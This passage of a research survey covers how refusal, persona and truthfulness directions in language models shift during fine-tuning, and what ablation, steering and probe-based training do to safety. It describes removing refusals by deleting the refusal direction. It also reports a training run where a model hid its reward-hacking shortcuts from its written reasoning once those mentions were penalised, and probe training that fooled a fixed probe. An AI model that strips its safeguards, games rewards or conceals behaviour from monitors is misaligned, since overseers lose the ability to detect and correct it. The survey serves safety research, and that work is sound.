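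*RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes two changes that are easy to confuse. Harmful requests may produce less activation along the same direction, or the direction itself may change. Suppose harmless requests average (0, 0) and harmful ones (4, 0). If fine-tuning moves the harmful average to (2, 0), the old direction still marks the concept, but more weakly. If the harmful average moves to (2, 2), the direction has turned by 45 degrees, and deleting the old direction still leaves the two averages 2 units apart.

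Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned three chat models on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue, and recomputed the refusal direction during training. The direction changed in all three models, most sharply during the first epoch, and the change was always strong in the layers near the output. They then penalized any change in the component of the training data's activations along the original direction. On Llama 2, ordinary fine-tuning raised the success rate of harmful requests from 6% to 61%. A mild penalty held it to 29%, and a strong penalty applied only in the early epochs held it to 20%, with no loss of accuracy on the reasoning task. On Llama 3, the mild penalty lowered the rate only from 71% to 63%.

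Du and colleagues conclude that drift is one cause of the loss of safety. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found that the two are only loosely linked. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in succession, which were writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They also trained some versions on 500 extra prompts, 350 of them harmful. For these prompts, the model learned either to give prepared answers, which refused the harmful requests, or to reproduce the original model's output scores.

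| Model and training | Cosine with original direction | Harmful requests answered | Refusals lost when the current direction is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1 | 52.1% | 42% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | none (refusals rose) |
| Tasks and prepared answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 19% |
| Tasks and original scores | 0.976 | 46.7% | 32% |
| Llama, original | 1 | 5.8% | 69% |
| Tasks only | 0.891 | 38.3% | 65% |
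| Tasks and prepared answers | 0.827 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Tasks and original scores | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |

On Mistral, the direction turned about equally far in the version that answered harmful requests most often and the version that answered them least often. The safer version also refused 66.4% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 13.0% for the original model.

These angles are large enough to matter for a projection. At a cosine of 0.737, the part of the new direction perpendicular to the old one has length √(1 − 0.737²) = 0.68, so deleting the old direction would leave about two thirds of the difference between the averages.

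Other directions change less. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Hongzhe Du, 2025) compared models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The truthfulness direction hardly changed and still worked for steering when moved between the two models, while the refusal direction differed and transferred poorly. Even truthfulness may be only partly stable, since *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the same kind of training moves the representation of sycophantic lies away from that of other lies.

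Directions for misaligned characters also seem fairly stable. Nadaf compared three models that other researchers had fine-tuned separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The models' activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a "toxic persona" feature became less active when the researchers retrained a misaligned model on good data, although it did not return to its original level. The feature therefore kept tracking misalignment through two rounds of fine-tuning. Nobody appears to have published the angle between a persona vector before and after preventative steering.

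*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) provides the closest parallel to Fel and colleagues' comparison of fixed and recomputed directions. The researchers trained two chat models, both of which complied with harmful requests, to move their activations to the harmless side of a probe. When the probe stayed fixed, its loss fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness score remained above 0.40 on a 0-to-1 scale. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmfulness fell substantially and general abilities stayed close to their original level.

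Part of that improvement is less useful than it looks, because the models with updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and a large share of their answers was broken text, especially from Mistral. The same method raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score under pressure to lie from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several, and its answers remained coherent.

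### A behaviour can outlast its direction

Language models can partly compensate for a deletion without further training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when models recalled facts, disabling one attention layer increased another's effect on the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested a broad sample of text and found similar compensation for single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. This compensation was widespread but imperfect and noisy.

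Some compensation happens without a backup mechanism. Language models repeatedly rescale their vectors to a standard size. If that size is length 1, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If the first entry is deleted before rescaling, the result is (0, 1), so the second entry is 1 instead of 0.8. Compensation also occurs because certain neurons normally cancel the output of earlier parts and have less to cancel when that output is missing.

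How a researcher deletes something affects how much repair there seems to be. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats setting a value to zero and setting it to its average as changes of different sizes, which can move activations outside their normal range. A later layer's response to the abnormal input may then look like repair.

The evidence on concept directions is mixed. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) found that deleting the refusal direction at every layer cut refusals from 92–99% to 2–6%, while deleting a random direction changed nothing. Deleting the refusal direction at the final layer alone was also enough to cut refusals. Nothing in these models compensated for the loss.

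Training can change that, as the last column of the table shows. Deleting the refusal direction removed 69% of the original Llama's refusals but only 6% after training on the prepared answers, even though Ruellan and Benavides-Prado recomputed the direction from the trained model. After training, refusal must have depended on something other than that direction. They tested only one direction, taken from a fixed layer, so deleting one from a better-chosen layer, or several together, might still have removed the refusals.

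A standard procedure for deleting refusal directions also had little effect on the models trained against updated probes. It changed their harmfulness scores by between −0.03 and +0.07, but raised the ordinary Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.76. This is weaker evidence for a second route, because the probe-trained models hardly ever refused explicitly, so the procedure had little refusal to remove.

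A concept can also have several directions from the start. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* used a version of INLP to separate a direction for truth in general from directions that apply only to particular subjects. Steering along the subject-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, but the general direction made it slightly worse. Erasing the general direction might therefore lower a probe's accuracy without changing the model's behavior much.

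Editing the weights after fine-tuning also does not ensure that a direction is gone. Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the weight matrices that write to the model's main vector. Artificially adding the trait still produced misalignment at the same dose as before the edit, and when Nadaf extracted the subspace again, about 97% of it lay inside the space the edit was meant to clear.

The best evidence that language models use other routes during training comes from results in the previous section. Deleting the training signal along the "evil" vector barely slowed the trait, and misalignment gradually returned in models that Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer. These experiments do not show what form the new encoding took. Nobody appears to have tested whether a language model moves a concept into products of features when LEACE is repeatedly refitted during fine-tuning, as Fel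 and colleagues' networks did.

### Steering when there is nothing to prevent

Kumar and colleagues test a removal method by checking whether it leaves a clean classifier clean. Chen and Arditi ran a similar test of preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the model on medical questions with correct answers, and separately on its own answers to medical questions. The second test is stricter because training a model on its own answers should change almost nothing, so any large change must come from the steering.

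Without steering, neither dataset made the model more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate. With steering, at a range of strengths and at every layer, the "evil" score stayed at zero, and the sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from above zero to about zero. MMLU scores hardly changed.

So steering did no measurable harm, but it still had an effect, as the simple model from the previous section predicts. If harmless data fit best when the total activation along the trait direction is 0, the loss is ½(a + ε)², and training moves the model's own activation a from 0 to −ε. Once the developer stops adding the vector, the model has less of the trait than it started with. That may be welcome for hallucination, but MMLU does not test whether a less sycophantic model also contradicts users who are right.

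In a preliminary test of the "evil" vector, the persona-vector researchers also checked whether the model still learned its task. Its rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4% after training on correct medical answers, both with and without steering. Its MMLU score was 72.4 before training, and afterward it was 72.3 with steering and 68.8 without.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* also found no loss in performance, in an independent experiment that applied steering while a model learned FoQA, a question-answering task in Faroese. Accuracy, averaged over five runs, rose from 42.5% with the weakest steering to 48.9% with the strongest. The paper suggests that the steering vector may prevent overfitting, but leaves open whether the gain would appear with other models or data.

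There is less evidence for projection. Nadaf reports that a harmless fine-tune still scored perfectly on its task when the persona subspace was missing, but does not count this as independent support. Nobody appears to have run the clean-model test with LEACE during language-model fine-tuning.

### When training targets the measure

Google has given an unusually clear example of training making a measure less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

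According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the 61% refers to how often the reasoning used terms related to such shortcuts. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If those signs rose in proportion to the number of shortcuts, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, since 1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 is about 4.1. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small and not part of any production model.

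This incident concerned written reasoning, not activations. A model can leave something out of its written reasoning and still represent it internally, so the result does not show that training against a concept direction makes the concept unreadable.

The probe experiments do concern activations, and their results are mixed. The fixed probe became useless as a measure. But after training against updated probes, new linear probes could still detect harmfulness with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. For dishonesty they reached 0.98 to 0.99, within 0.01 of the original values. These probes classified existing answers, so the results show that the model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text. It is less certain that the probes would detect the trained model's own misbehaviour.

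Preventative steering and projection do not reward a model for a low probe score, so they may be less likely to make the probe unreliable. They can still shift the activations that a persona vector is used to measure. A developer who used the same vector to steer the model and to check the result could mistake that shift for a change in behaviour. No one seems to have tested whether a newly computed persona vector stays reliable after either treatment.

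### How fine-tuning changes the risks

A language model has usually learned the concept before fine-tuning begins, so developers can find the concept's direction in advance. That direction is less likely to become outdated than one from an encoder that is still forming its features. But the model may also have encoded the concept in several ways during its earlier training, which makes it more likely that another direction can replace one that is removed.

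Small updates reduce the risk of drift without ruling it out. LoRA restricts the change to a weight matrix to a low rank, but even a change of rank one can copy a concept from a direction a to another direction b, by turning h into

h + (a · h) b.

The refusal direction rotated in experiments with adapters of rank 8 and rank 16. Short training probably offers more protection than low rank, because a network needs time to build up the new encoding. Projection's success also doesn't depend entirely on LoRA. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt projected out a misaligned direction in models of two other sizes, using a different fine-tuning method, and that misalignment fell in both.

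Drift is harder to notice and correct when the fine-tuning data has no concept labels, because developers cannot use that data to recompute the direction. They can still keep a small labelled set and run it through the current model during training, as in the experiments with updated probes.

Estimating the direction from separate examples helps when the concept and the task are correlated. In classifiers, that correlation tilted the estimated direction towards the task. This is less likely with separate prompts, because the direction does not pick up the correlation in the fine-tuning data. The prompts can introduce correlations of their own, though. Nadaf's persona subspace, for instance, overlapped with the direction for behaving like an assistant, with an average cosine of 0.565. When the overlap was removed before projecting, the model still gave no misaligned answers.

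Open-ended output makes hidden encodings more likely. A language model usually has many nonlinear layers after the intervention, which could use a concept stored as a product of features. Its output is also harder to check than a classifier's. A classifier that has lost useful information gets more labels wrong, but a language model may score well on harmlessness by writing nonsense, as some of the probe-trained models did.

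Developers who fine-tune a model mainly want its behaviour to generalise well and do not need to hide the concept from an attacker, so much of what went wrong with adversarial training matters less here. If a new probe can still detect "evil" in the activations, that is harmless in itself and may help with monitoring.

The most important test is whether the behaviour returns in a new context, a greater risk for a language model than for a classifier with a fixed range of inputs. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments in which mixing in other data, later fine-tuning on harmless data and inoculation prompting all hid misalignment from general tests, but the models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled their training context.

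Finally, a debiased classifier normally keeps its projection in use, but developers usually remove the intervention from a language model at deployment. Removing a projection makes failure more likely, because the old encoding may return alongside a new one, as in the earlier two-feature example. Preventative steering depends on removing the vector, but if the steering strength does not suit the data, the model may keep some of the trait or move further from it than the developer intended.
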